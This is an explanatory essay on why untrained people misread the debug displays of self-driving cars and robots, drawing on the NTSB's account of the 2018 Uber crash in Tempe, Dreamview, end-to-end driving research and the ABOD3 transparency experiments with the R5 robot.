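# Why untrained observers struggle to read the debug displays of autonomous systems, and what this means for human oversight

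## What a debug display is and who reads it

A debug display is a screen or log view that engineers build to follow the internal state of an autonomous system and find faults in it. Autonomous systems are robots, self-driving cars and software agents that choose their actions without a person commanding each one. A system's internal state includes the objects it has detected, the paths it predicts for them, and its current goal, plan and mode. Engineers make these displays for one another, but other people also read them, or pictures made from them, often as untrained observers who have not learned how the system works or what the symbols mean.

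Dreamview, the browser-based display for the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo self-driving software, is a good example because Apollo's public *Dreamview Usage Table* explains every mark on the screen. The main view is an animated road scene with the autonomous car in it. Coloured boxes represent nearby vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "unknown" obstacles. Each box has a short yellow text label, an arrow for its velocity, a white arrow for its heading, and lines in the box's own colour extending ahead of it. A thick red line, a curving green band and sometimes an orange patch appear on the road. A coloured marker that Apollo calls a "decision fence" also appears occasionally.

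An engineer reads all this as a set of separate estimates, any of which could be wrong. The yellow text gives the obstacle's tracking number, distance and speed. If the number changes while the cyclist outside is plainly the same, the software has lost the object and started tracking it again. The red line is the suggested route, and the green band is the trajectory the car is about to follow. Where they diverge, the reason may be the orange patch, which marks an area to avoid. A stop fence has one of twelve icons showing the reason for the stop, from a red light to "auto mode is not ready". A side panel shows the delay between messages on each data channel, and a growing delay means that part of the display is out of date.

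An untrained viewer sees something like a sparse video game. The trade magazine Digital Engineering 24/7 says that a bare view of this sort looks, to the untrained eye, like polygons in motion. The viewer will still understand some of it, because a box that moves down a lane at traffic speed is obviously a car. Marks that resemble familiar things probably cause more trouble than marks that resemble nothing. Red usually means stop, but in Dreamview the thick red line shows the route. Green suggests that the road is clear, but the green band shows only the path that the software has chosen, which may be wrong. Missing objects cause even more trouble. If a pedestrian on the street does not appear on the screen, the detector may have missed the person, or somebody may have switched off that layer in a menu. A viewer who does not know about the menu cannot tell which.

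### From sensor to steering wheel

The marks make more sense in the order in which the software produces them.

In the first stage, sensing, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw measurements. Detecting means picking objects out of those measurements and assigning each to a class. Digital Engineering 24/7 gives the example of a car 20 metres away at 75 degrees in the centre lane. Detectors commonly learn their classes from recordings that people have labelled by hand. The start-up Drive.ai estimated that labelling one hour of driving takes about 800 human hours, according to Digital Trends' *self-driving cars use dashboard displays so passengers won't stress out*. Tracking then joins the detections from one moment to the next into a single object with a history, which provides the speed and the number in yellow text. Predicting extends each object's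 movement a little way into the future. Planning chooses what the car will do (stop, follow, yield, overtake, change lane) and works out a trajectory. Acting turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking, which Dreamview shows as percentages.

Engineers often group the early steps together. *Engineering Uber's Self-Driving Car Visualization Platform for the Web* (Chen, 2017) lists three stages: perception, prediction and motion planning. However the steps are divided, each stage uses the previous stage's output, so an early mistake carries through to later ones. If the tracker drops an object's history, the predictor has little to base its forecast on, and the planner may then choose a path that suits the predicted scene but not the real one.

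Displays for other machines cover other parts of this chain. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes ABOD3, an editor that draws a robot's plan as a graph. Each element of the plan flashes when the robot's planner calls it, glows according to how often it is called, and dims when the calls stop. The graph mostly shows planning, with few boxes or lanes. A software agent's display is usually a running text list of the steps it has taken.

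### Passenger displays, logs and replays

A passenger display is a simplified view of the system's internal state, made for riders or drivers. It starts from the same data as the debug display but serves a different purpose. Drive.ai used a screen in the car to reassure passengers and a separate three-dimensional view, showing mapping, localization and motion planning, for its engineers.

Waymo's early passenger screen shows how much a display changes when its purpose changes. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Ryan Powell, who led design research at the company, explains that riders see only some of what the sensors capture. The screen shows a green path for the car's trajectory, dimmed buildings, flat blue rectangles for other vehicles, and pedestrians drawn from the actual laser points, because riders liked to see arms and legs moving. It also displays messages explaining why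 the car has stopped. Waymo had tried drawing nearby vehicles from laser points too, but a laser reflects only off the side of a vehicle that faces the sensor. The vehicles looked half-finished, "almost like an error", and the designers worried that riders would doubt the technology. An engineer would have recognized the partial shapes as an accurate picture of what the lidar had measured, but Waymo dropped them because they would have misled riders.

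A log is the time-stamped record of a system's data. Chen describes vehicle logs as covering what the vehicle is doing, what its sensors pick up and how it acts. People can make pictures or video from a log at any later time, and the result is called a replay. The best-known log that outsiders later had to interpret is from the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Replays look like footage, which can be a little misleading. Chen reports that Uber's platform typically drew a snippet of log as 60 to 100 layers of data at 30 to 50 frames a second, and that users could move the viewpoint during playback to places where no camera had been. Engineers could also view alternative decisions and future moments, and compare simulations from two versions of the software. To help viewers tell these apart, Uber's designers drew cars, lane markings and signs realistically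 and gave the algorithms' output (classes, predictions, plans) abstract shapes and colours. This helps viewers who know the convention, but others see a single moving scene that mixes measurements, forecasts and events that may never have happened.

### Who reads these displays

Chen's platform served engineers and vehicle operators at one company. Many other people read debug displays, and readers differ most in how long they have to think.

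| Reader | What the reader usually has | What the reader must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The full debug display, live or from a log, for as long as needed | Whether the behaviour is a fault, and which stage produced it |
| Safety operator | The road, and perhaps a screen in the test car, for seconds | Whether to take over the driving now |
| Remote assistant | Camera feeds and some view of the vehicle's state, for seconds or minutes | What answer or advice to give a vehicle that cannot proceed |
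| Passenger | The passenger display | Whether all is well, or whether to call for help or get out |
| Police officer or firefighter | The outside of the vehicle, rarely any screen | Whether the vehicle is about to move, and whether it is safe to approach |
| Investigator | Logs and replays, for months | What the system detected, when, and what went wrong |
| Regulator | Company reports, sometimes with replays | Whether the vehicles may stay on the road |
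| Juror | A replay with an expert's commentary, for part of a trial | Who is at fault |

Some of these people are overseers, who are expected to notice when the system is going wrong and to stop or correct it. A car's level of driving automation determines who its overseer is. The industry takes these levels from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International revised with the International Organization for Standardization in 2021. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives frequent misunderstanding of the concepts as one reason for the revision.

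SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. Choi explains in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* that the driver remains in charge at Levels 0 to 2. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking, Level 1 supports the driver with steering or speed, and Level 2 does both at once. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request, at Level 4 the system can reach a safe stop without help but works only under set conditions, and Level 5 has no such conditions. SAE International calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and reserves "automated driving systems" for Levels 3 to 5.

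Two arrangements matter most for reading displays. In driver assistance (Level 2), the owner behind the wheel is the overseer and must watch both the road and the machine, with at most a passenger display to read. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) places Tesla's Autopilot in this class. In a driverless car, normally Level 4, nobody on board has to supervise, and any remaining human help comes over a network. GlobalSpec notes that the 2021 revision added terms for two kinds of remote help. A remote driver drives the vehicle, while a remote assistant only supplies information or advice and leaves the driving to the system. The difference affects how the vehicle is classified. In a pair of examples, SAE International puts the vehicle that needs remote driving at Level 3 and the one that needs only remote assistance at Level 4. Safety operators work at a stage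 between driver assistance and driverless operation, when engineers want a car to become driverless but do not yet trust it alone on the road.

### Three reasons why a reader fails

A person may fail to understand an autonomous system because they lack access to its display. A firefighter beside a stationary driverless car usually has no display to look at, and a Waymo rider has only partial access, because the screen shows only what the designers chose to draw.

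A person may also see the full display without knowing what its symbols mean. A juror, for example, might mistake a pedestrian's predicted path for the path the pedestrian actually walked.

Sometimes nobody can explain the system, including the people who made it. When a neural network does the detecting, an engineer can watch a box's label change from "bicycle" to "unknown" and be unable to say why, because the network computes the label from millions of learned numerical weights and no one wrote a rule for it.

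People use terms like "black box" for lack of access, unfamiliar symbols and inexplicable workings, but the remedies have little in common. Lack of access is a matter for companies, courts and legislators. Unfamiliar symbols require training or a better display. Inexplicable workings are a research problem that a course in reading Dreamview will not solve. ABOD3 is a useful example because its symbols are the only one of these obstacles. The robot that Theodorou and colleagues used ran on a plan that its developers had designed element by element, so its actions could be explained, and the display was available. A newcomer would still have to learn what a flashing element means.

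Unfamiliar symbols are the main subject here, but the other two problems also come up. Simplifying a display so that untrained observers can read it removes some of the information they had access to. And when the makers cannot say what produced a behaviour, an observer who knows every symbol may still confidently read a state from the display that had little to do with that behaviour.

Jurors and safety operators need details that a display designed to reassure passengers leaves out, and an operator may have only two seconds to read them. Theodorou and colleagues partly support the opposing view, that everyone except the developer should get a passenger display. They argue that different users need different levels of abstraction, and that showing all the information to everybody would overload people until the system became unusable. They also cite a 2007 field study by Tullio and colleagues,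 in which users without a technical background neither understood nor retained technical information such as sensor inputs. But the same users did grasp basic ideas of machine learning, so the limit seems to lie more in the kind of information than in the people.

### What an overseer has to do

The standard account of what such a person needs comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided situation awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of a situation. Comprehension is understanding what they mean together. Projection is working out what will happen next. Endsley treated deciding and acting as separate, later steps that can fail even when all three succeed.

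If a test car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and a cyclist approaches from a side street, the safety operator watching Dreamview must first perceive a bicycle box with a line running ahead of it. To comprehend the scene, the operator must know that the line is a forecast, that it crosses the green band, and that no dotted line connects the bicycle to a yield fence, which means the planner has made no decision to give way. The operator can then project almost at once that the car will hold its speed and hit the cyclist. The operator must then brake, and the car covers about 14 metres for every second this reasoning takes. An untrained observer can perceive every box and line correctly without understanding what they mean or predicting what the car will do.

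The operator can also see cyclists through the windscreen, and for much of the job the road is a better source than the display. But the operator cannot see through the windscreen whether the car is going to yield. An operator who waits to learn this from the car's motion has already lost part of the braking distance.

The overseer also cannot just wait for an alarm. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a robot which reports only the behaviour it detects as abnormal may replace one black box with another, since there is no guarantee that it will detect its own misbehaviour. Showing everything doesn't work either, because a reactive robot of the kind they describe can make thousands of calls a minute to the elements of its plan, and events may occur too quickly for a person to tell them apart.

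Comprehension and projection both depend on a mental model, which is a person's working idea of what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. People use this model to fill in what the screen leaves out. It also shapes their trust in the system. Theodorou and colleagues call trust calibrated when a user has such a model, relies on the system within its capabilities and knows its limits. They report that in an early experiment, people who watched a robot alongside its ABOD3 display formed more accurate models of it.

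People who haven't been taught to read a display rely on a mental model from elsewhere, usually from human drivers or other screens. When Waymo's designers first tried to show on the hailing app's map where a car could pull over, some early users mistook the marks for traffic information, presumably because coloured streets show traffic on the maps they already knew.

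## How a machine's internal state becomes a picture

A box on a debug display is the output of a series of calculations. Each step passes its result to the next and discards most of the evidence behind it. To judge how far to trust the box, a reader has to reconstruct that evidence from knowledge of the system, which engineers often do without noticing.

The log from a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much missing information an observer has to fill in. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber for a playback of the car's data and built a timeline from it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* contains the timeline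 and the software's rules, so an outsider can trace how the software got from the first radar echo of the woman to a symbol.

### From an echo to a symbol

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which at the recorded speed of 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) put her about 110 metres away. Radar and lidar both return a scatter of reflections, and detection software decides which of them belong to one object and which to ignore. Typically it gives each candidate object a score and keeps those above a threshold. The screen shows the objects it kept without their scores, and omits the candidates that fell just short. A reader also has to know how far each sensor reaches. The Uber car's lidar had a stated range of over 100 metres, and it detected her 0.4 seconds after the radar, at about 100 metres. The radar reached 180 metres, but only in a beam 20 degrees wide. If the car's display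 had shown an empty road 150 metres ahead, that would have meant only that the radar had found nothing in that beam.

The software then assigned her one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (an unknown object). A classifier normally computes a score for every class and passes on only the highest-scoring one. If it rates an object 40 percent vehicle, 35 percent bicycle and 25 percent other (invented figures), the box is labelled "vehicle", just as it would be at 99 percent. The sensors may also give conflicting readings. Uber's software combined radar, lidar and camera data using a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and recent observations over older ones. Someone who sees only the label cannot tell whether the readings conflicted.

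The software also needs a track of each object's positions over time, because a single position doesn't show motion. A person crossing at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is easy to confuse with measurement error. Over a full second the person moves 1.4 metres, which is much harder to mistake. Two boxes may look the same on the display even though one is based on a second of tracking and the other on a single position.

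Uber's software predicted an object's path by assigning it a goal based on its class, combining that goal with the object's track, and generating several possible paths. The NTSB timeline shows at most one path at a time and omits the rejected ones, which would matter to anyone trying to judge how sure the software was. According to a note under the timeline, prediction also relied on numerous factors not listed there.

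The planner compared an object's predicted path with the car's own and responded to the object only if the paths crossed, by changing the plan or beginning to avoid the hazard. On a screen, the box for an object that doesn't affect the plan looks the same as the box for one the car is steering around, unless the display adds a mark such as Dreamview's yield fence. The screen also hides differences in timing. Each stage works on whatever the previous stage last sent, so the label, predicted path and plan in one frame may belong to slightly different moments. In Tempe, the software made a plan to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact and kept it until new data made it impossible 0.3 seconds later.

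In the last step, the software draws the picture. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* on the crash reproduces a frame of Uber's playback from about 1.3 seconds before impact, with a key to its colours. Yellow bands mark the distance ahead, orange lines mark the centres of the mapped lanes, and a purple area with a green centre line marks the path the car travelled. In Dreamview, green marks the path the car is about to take, so someone who had learned one of these displays could easily misread the other. The colours in the key all refer to the road or the car, and none shows what the software expected the pedestrian to do.

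### The Tempe log

The table follows the NTSB's rows. The last two columns are illustrations worked out from the software's rules and the everyday meaning of the words. They are not experimental results.

| Seconds before impact | What the log records | What an engineer infers | What a lay reader would probably infer (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Car starts to accelerate from 35 mph | The speed limit has gone up | The car sees a clear road |
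| 5.8 | Car reaches 44 mph | Normal driving, just under the limit of 45 | Nothing unusual |
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle. No predicted path. Not in the car's path | First contact, from one sensor, with no forecast yet | The car has seen another car |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other. Static. Not in the car's path | A new object with no history and no speed, so "static" is a default | Something is standing still, off to one side |
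| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle. Static. Not in the car's path | New label, so still no usable history | A stopped car |
| 3.9 | Vehicle. Moving along the left lane, next to the car | The label has lasted, and the forecast follows the lane | A car is driving in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label alternates several times between vehicle and other. Path alternates between static and left lane | The classifier cannot settle, and no history survives for long | There are several objects, or the car is still working it out |
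| 2.6 | Bicycle. Static. Not in the car's path | Another new label, and the history has gone again | The car has recognised the bicycle |
| 2.5 | Bicycle. Moving along the left lane | The lane has supplied the forecast again | A cyclist is riding in the next lane and will stay there |
| 1.5 | Other. Static. Partly in the car's path. Plan to steer around it | Her position has triggered a plan that assumes she will stay put | The car has seen the danger and is avoiding it |
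| 1.2 | Bicycle. In the car's lane and fully in its path. Steering around it is no longer possible | An emergency, so the software now withholds braking for one second | The car is braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle. Still in the car's path. Alarm, and a plan to slow gradually | The software cannot avoid the collision within its limits, so it will not brake fully | The car is braking hard and has warned the operator |
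| 0.02 | Operator takes the steering wheel | Manual control, far too late to matter | The operator has overruled the car |
| 0.7 after | Operator brakes | The car itself never made an emergency stop | The operator reacted too late |

In Uber's software, an object's label affected how the car predicted the object's path, though a lay reader takes the label only as a description of what is on the street. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history it had already gathered to predict the object's path. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other". It assumed that such an object would stay at its current position, and treated it as a possible obstacle only if that position lay directly in the car's path.

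Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the software changed the walking woman's label several times. Under these rules, each change left it with her position but no history, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle there normally would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so neither required the planner to brake. An engineer would read the changing label as a sign that the software could not identify what it had detected, which is a good reason to slow down. The NTSB describes no rule that would have made the planner do so.

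The label "pedestrian" might not have been enough either. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only while it continually classified them as pedestrians. In this case it never applied that label, which the NTSB attributes to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

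The published rules don't fully explain the log. At both 2.6 and 1.2 seconds, the system had a newly labelled bicycle without a history, but it predicted a static path the first time and a path along the car's own lane the second. The rules account for the path along the lane, because the system could assign a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving with the traffic. The static path presumably came from one of the factors that the table leaves out.

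A screen doesn't show the braking rule either. The software defined an emergency as a situation that needed a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected one, it withheld braking for a second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

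By a rough calculation, stopping from the car's speed within those two limits takes about 42 metres, not counting processing delays. The car was still about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software placed a bicycle safely in the next lane. By the time the software recognised the emergency, the car was only about 21 metres away.

The recorded speeds can also mislead an observer. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows the car slowing from 44.8 mph at 3.9 seconds before impact to 43.8 mph at 1.5 seconds. The car was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact, but on a replay with a speedometer this would look like caution.

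Uber later changed the software so that an object kept its earlier positions when its label changed, and removed action suppression. When the NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran the crash data through a newer version of the software. It reported that this version correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough data to prevent her death. But this was the company's own simulation, and because it tested many changes together, it cannot show how much keeping the earlier positions mattered by itself. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors.

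### What counted as a fault

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber's data showed the self-driving system working normally when the car hit the woman, with "no faults or diagnostic messages". This will baffle anyone who has just read the table, unless they take "fault" as engineers do, to mean a failed component. The NTSB's later account of how the software handed back control supports this reading. In that account, a sudden handover followed an operational error in a sensor, or a system fault "such as problems with data recording". On the night of the crash, the sensors worked and the computer recorded their data, so there was no fault to report.

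Diagnostic software can detect a failed component by comparing its behavior with what is expected. If a lidar should send data many times a second and has stopped, it is plainly broken. The software can't check the label "vehicle" this way, because the car would need a separate, reliable source of correct labels, which would make the classifier largely unnecessary.

Not all engineers use "fault" so narrowly, and many would call the rule that threw away her tracking history a design fault. But that rule ran exactly as Uber had written it. Theodorou and colleagues' warning about robots that report only the abnormal behaviour they detect applies here, because the Uber car had no means of detecting that its judgement was wrong. A clean diagnostic screen would have told an overseer that the equipment was running, and nothing about whether the car understood the road. (The operator's tablet displayed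 the route and the car's movement, not the changing labels.)

Even professional investigators working with Uber's help needed time to work out the system's rules, and they had to revise their account. The NTSB first put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and wrote that the system was not designed to alert the operator. Its final report changed the time to 1.2 seconds and described a one-second delay followed by an alarm.

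### Whether the picture shows the cause

The log shows that the software initiated a plan to slow down 0.2 seconds before impact. It recorded this decision but not what the brakes did, and because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowing began before the operator took the wheel.

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania misread a light on their control panel. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system had opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. The light was working, but it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. When it indicated that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, the operators assumed that the valve had shut. According to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22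 minutes and drained water that the reactor needed for cooling.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a display or explanation shows what actually determined the behaviour. For a light or a box on a screen, it depends on where the signal comes from. Uber's software was modular, with separate parts for detection, prediction and planning that passed results along. In such a system, the boxes on a debug display can come straight from the data that the planner uses. When they do, a bicycle shown moving along the left lane is also what the planner is working with. A Tempe display could have been faithful in this sense and still have misled almost anyone who did not know the rules.

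Carmakers have been moving away from this design. Several now train their systems end to end, so errors in the final driving output adjust every part of the network, including the parts that process camera images. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the head of Tesla's AI team, told a conference that the company's cars no longer explicitly detect vehicles or road boundaries. The system takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next driving action. He acknowledged that the team had used a modular design because it was much easier to debug, but said that the connection between perception and planning lost critical information, and that human preferences about driving were very hard to write as code.

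Tesla's network can still produce a picture. Elluswamy said that engineers can prompt the same model to output objects, traffic lights, road boundaries or a three-dimensional map of occupied space, and can use these outputs to debug it. They can also ask it in plain language why it made a decision, but there is the same doubt about whether the written answer reflects how the network made that decision. In the car, he said, only the control actions matter and "everything else is auxiliary", though the auxiliary outputs can help the network to predict the right actions. He did not say whether the picture on a customer's screen comes from these outputs. If it does, a box on that screen is an extra output of the network that drives the car, and the network does not have to use it to plan.

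Waymo's design falls somewhere between the two. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network works out during training. The system also produces structured descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road. A slide in *ML at Waymo* by Tsui (2026), who heads the company's machine-learning platform, lists "driving actions" and "agent predictions", which are predictions about other road users, next to each other as outputs. On that basis, a display of these predictions would show something produced alongside the driving decision, whereas in Uber's software the predicted path of a pedestrian was an input to the plan.

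The embeddings also hold far more than a box can show. As Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains, programmers of early systems chose what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. A network that learns its own description may also capture the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs. The article suggests that Waymo's commercial cars use a method like this from one of the company's 2024 research papers, though Waymo provided few details. If so, a pedestrian's turned head could influence the car while the screen showed only a box marked "pedestrian".

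Waymo says its structured objects allow the car to validate its decisions as it drives. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that decisions in a pure end-to-end system are hard to understand, and describes a separate onboard system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The two accounts together suggest that this checker relies on the structured objects. If it does, a box on the display could reliably indicate why the car rejected a trajectory but not why it proposed one.

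### What the boxes share with the driving

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains that the network's side tasks and its driving decision rely on the same intermediate representations. This is a good reason to expect some connection between an auxiliary picture and the driving. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian as a side task, the information may be missing from those shared layers, in which case the planner did not have it either. A missing box is therefore a useful clue, but a box that is present is less informative because the planner may have had the information and not used it.

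*PRIX* (2025) trained a camera-only planner and scored it on a benchmark that combines safety and progress. The planner scored 70.4 when trained on the driving task alone, and its score rose as training included more side tasks, such as predicting bounding boxes. Learning to draw the scene evidently improved features that the planner relied on.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes a network in which an object detector and a planner both use a grid of features laid out like a map around the car. The planner did not use the detector's output. With the full grid of 100 by 100 cells, the car succeeded on 36 percent of the routes in a simulator benchmark. When the researchers cut off the sides of the grid and merged the rest into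 25 by 15 patches, success rose to 57 percent. Merging further, to 20 by 12, lowered it to 41 percent.

The finer grid made the driving worse, although earlier studies had found that finer grids improve object detection. Holtz and colleagues found that, with the full grid, the planner's attention often went to distant spots that were hidden or irrelevant. They suspect that the planner had memorised landmarks from its training data. If so, someone watching the detection boxes could have seen an accurate picture of the street without knowing that the car was steering by a landmark.

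Looking inside the network gives a more detailed answer. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the first network's internal activity into features that people can often name. They measured how strongly a feature responds to a scene separately from how much it contributes to the score of a possible path. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns responded strongly but lowered the score of the path the network chose, which was straight ahead. Another feature, for a car close in front, affected the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars in the training data often stop close behind one another at lights and the network had learned to use a nearby car as a clue about the signal.

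A display that showed the car ahead and the traffic light would have been correct about both, but most viewers would have assumed that the autonomous car was responding to the light itself. Motzkus and Bernhard found an even plainer mismatch in a different driving model, where removing the rear camera did not change the features they were tracking at all. A screen could show the traffic behind that car perfectly, even though none of that traffic would have affected the car's plan.

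Some newer designs produce fewer intermediate results that a display could show. In *Perception in Plan* (2025), the network plans a few steps at a time and uses candidate trajectories to select which regions to examine next. It has no complete picture of the street before planning starts, so a display that shows one misrepresents the order in which the network worked. *GGDriver* (2026) describes a planner trained without any object-detection task. The planner selects parts of the camera image along each possible path and uses them to score that path. To display boxes around objects, such a car would need an additional detector, whose accuracy would not affect the plan.

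Researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing it and seeing whether the driving changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers at Purdue University applied this test to a simple planner that used a single camera. They edited images in pairs, for example to change a traffic light or to add or remove a stop sign, and identified internal features that responded consistently. When they turned individual features up or down, the planned braking, curvature and sideways position shifted steadily. This is much stronger evidence that a feature affects the driving than a correctly placed box on the display. But the test requires access to the network's internal activity, and a safety operator or juror usually has only the screen.

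## What untrained observers understand from these displays

Experiments are needed to find out what untrained people understand from a display, since the lay readings in the Tempe table were only illustrations. The most direct experiment used ABOD3, the display that draws a robot's plan as a graph. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested it on 100 people, most of whom had never worked with a robot. The robot ran a short plan that the researchers understood completely, so they knew the right answer to every question they asked, which would not be possible with a self-driving car that has learned to drive from data.

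### The R5 experiments

The robot, R5, is a cheap tracked vehicle with a moving head. It has infrared sensors for close obstacles, an ultrasonic range finder, and a heat sensor for finding people. Its job is to search a space for humans, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. Its plan consists of six "drives", each of which is a goal with a condition that triggers it and a priority that determines which goal the robot pursues when several are triggered. The table lists them from highest to lowest priority, although Sleep starts with a very low priority that rises over time.

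| Drive | What triggers it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed, and the robot is near an obstacle and not busy confirming a human | Shuts down for a fixed period to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head is not scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
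| Detect Human | The heat sensor responds, something is close ahead, and the robot has moved on from the last person it found | Moves about and flashes coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns |
| Roam | The robot is not asleep | Drives around, steering clear of obstacles |

Someone watching R5 without a display sees a small machine that wanders, pauses, flashes its lights and backs away from things, for reasons that are hard to guess. For example, R5 flashes its lights to get a person to move about in front of it, because the movement keeps triggering its heat sensor and confirms that somebody is there. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) note in a companion paper, *Robot transparency*, that even designers have difficulty working out the behaviour of their own robots just by watching them.

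ABOD3 displayed the six drives as labelled boxes and highlighted the active ones. The researchers did not explain the display to the participants. In the first study, 45 people watched a five-minute online video in which R5 moved around a pen and met a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included the ABOD3 display, synchronised with the robot, and the other 22 saw only the robot. In the second study, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor beside the pen showed the display for 27 of them and was off for the other 28.

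Afterwards the participants wrote down in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 without knowing whether the participant had seen the display.

### What the display added

People scored much higher with the display. The average score in the online study was 1.86 out of 6 without the display and 3.39 with it. At the science centre, it was 1.89 without and 3.52 with. These gains are about 0.86 and 0.92 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If the scores followed a bell curve, which is only roughly possible on such a short scale, a person who had seen the display would outscore one who had not about 73 times in 100. The two studies used different people in very different settings, so their similar results are unlikely to be due to chance.

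But viewers of the display still earned less than 60 percent of the points, on a robot with six drives whose names were on the screen. The science-centre result may be even lower than it looks. The researchers had dropped a question from the online study, about why the robot sometimes stopped, because people understood it in different ways. They reworded it for the science centre and counted it, which would make the maximum 8 points, yet the results table still gives the scale as 0 to 6. If the maximum was 8, the visitors who saw the display earned 44 percent. (The effect size is the same either way.)

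The dropped question concerned the Sleep box, which lit up whenever R5 stood still with its lights off. Only one of the 23 online viewers who saw the box connected it with this behavior, partly because the wording led some people to think the question was about R5's brief pauses to look around. With the clearer wording, six visitors answered correctly.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Scores varied much more among people who saw the display than among those who didn't, with standard deviations of about 2.1 and 1.4 points. The larger spread is roughly what one would get if every score from 0 to 6 were equally common. Some people evidently learned a lot from the display while others learned very little. A company that wants to put an untrained person in front of a screen can't rely on the average, because it needs that particular person to understand.

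Some misunderstandings were elaborate, even among people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. One thought R5 might be making a three-dimensional map and would then throw something into a bucket. Another believed it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. The pen contained a bucket, and a picture was in view. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate model of the robot built a plausible story from such cues, and perhaps from what they already knew about robots.

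In both studies, people who saw the display were also more likely to say that the robot was "thinking". In the online study, 65 percent of them said so, against 36 percent of those who hadn't seen it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. At the science centre the figures were 56 and 46 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings of the robot's intelligence hardly changed in either study. The researchers had expected people to describe the robot in fewer human terms once they could see how it worked. They suspect that people think of moving around a room as easy and were surprised by how many steps it took. It isn't obvious that the viewers were wrong, since a robot that keeps choosing between six goals is doing something that many people would loosely call thinking.

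People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the online study, 68 percent of those who had not seen the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but as a group they earned only 31 percent of the points. At the science centre, the display raised the share who said they understood from 50 to 89 percent. *Better Together?* (2024) describes the opposite mismatch from earlier work, in which a fully transparent model can improve measured understanding but overwhelm non-experts, who then feel that they understand less.

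### From six drives to a full debug display

R5's display was close to a best case. The researchers hid the lower branches of the plan and showed mostly the six drives, with labels in ordinary English. One label, "Detect Human", is nearly the correct answer to the question about the robot's task, so part of the gain may have come simply from reading the labels. Dreamview gives newcomers much less of this help, since a viewer cannot tell from a green band that it is a plan.

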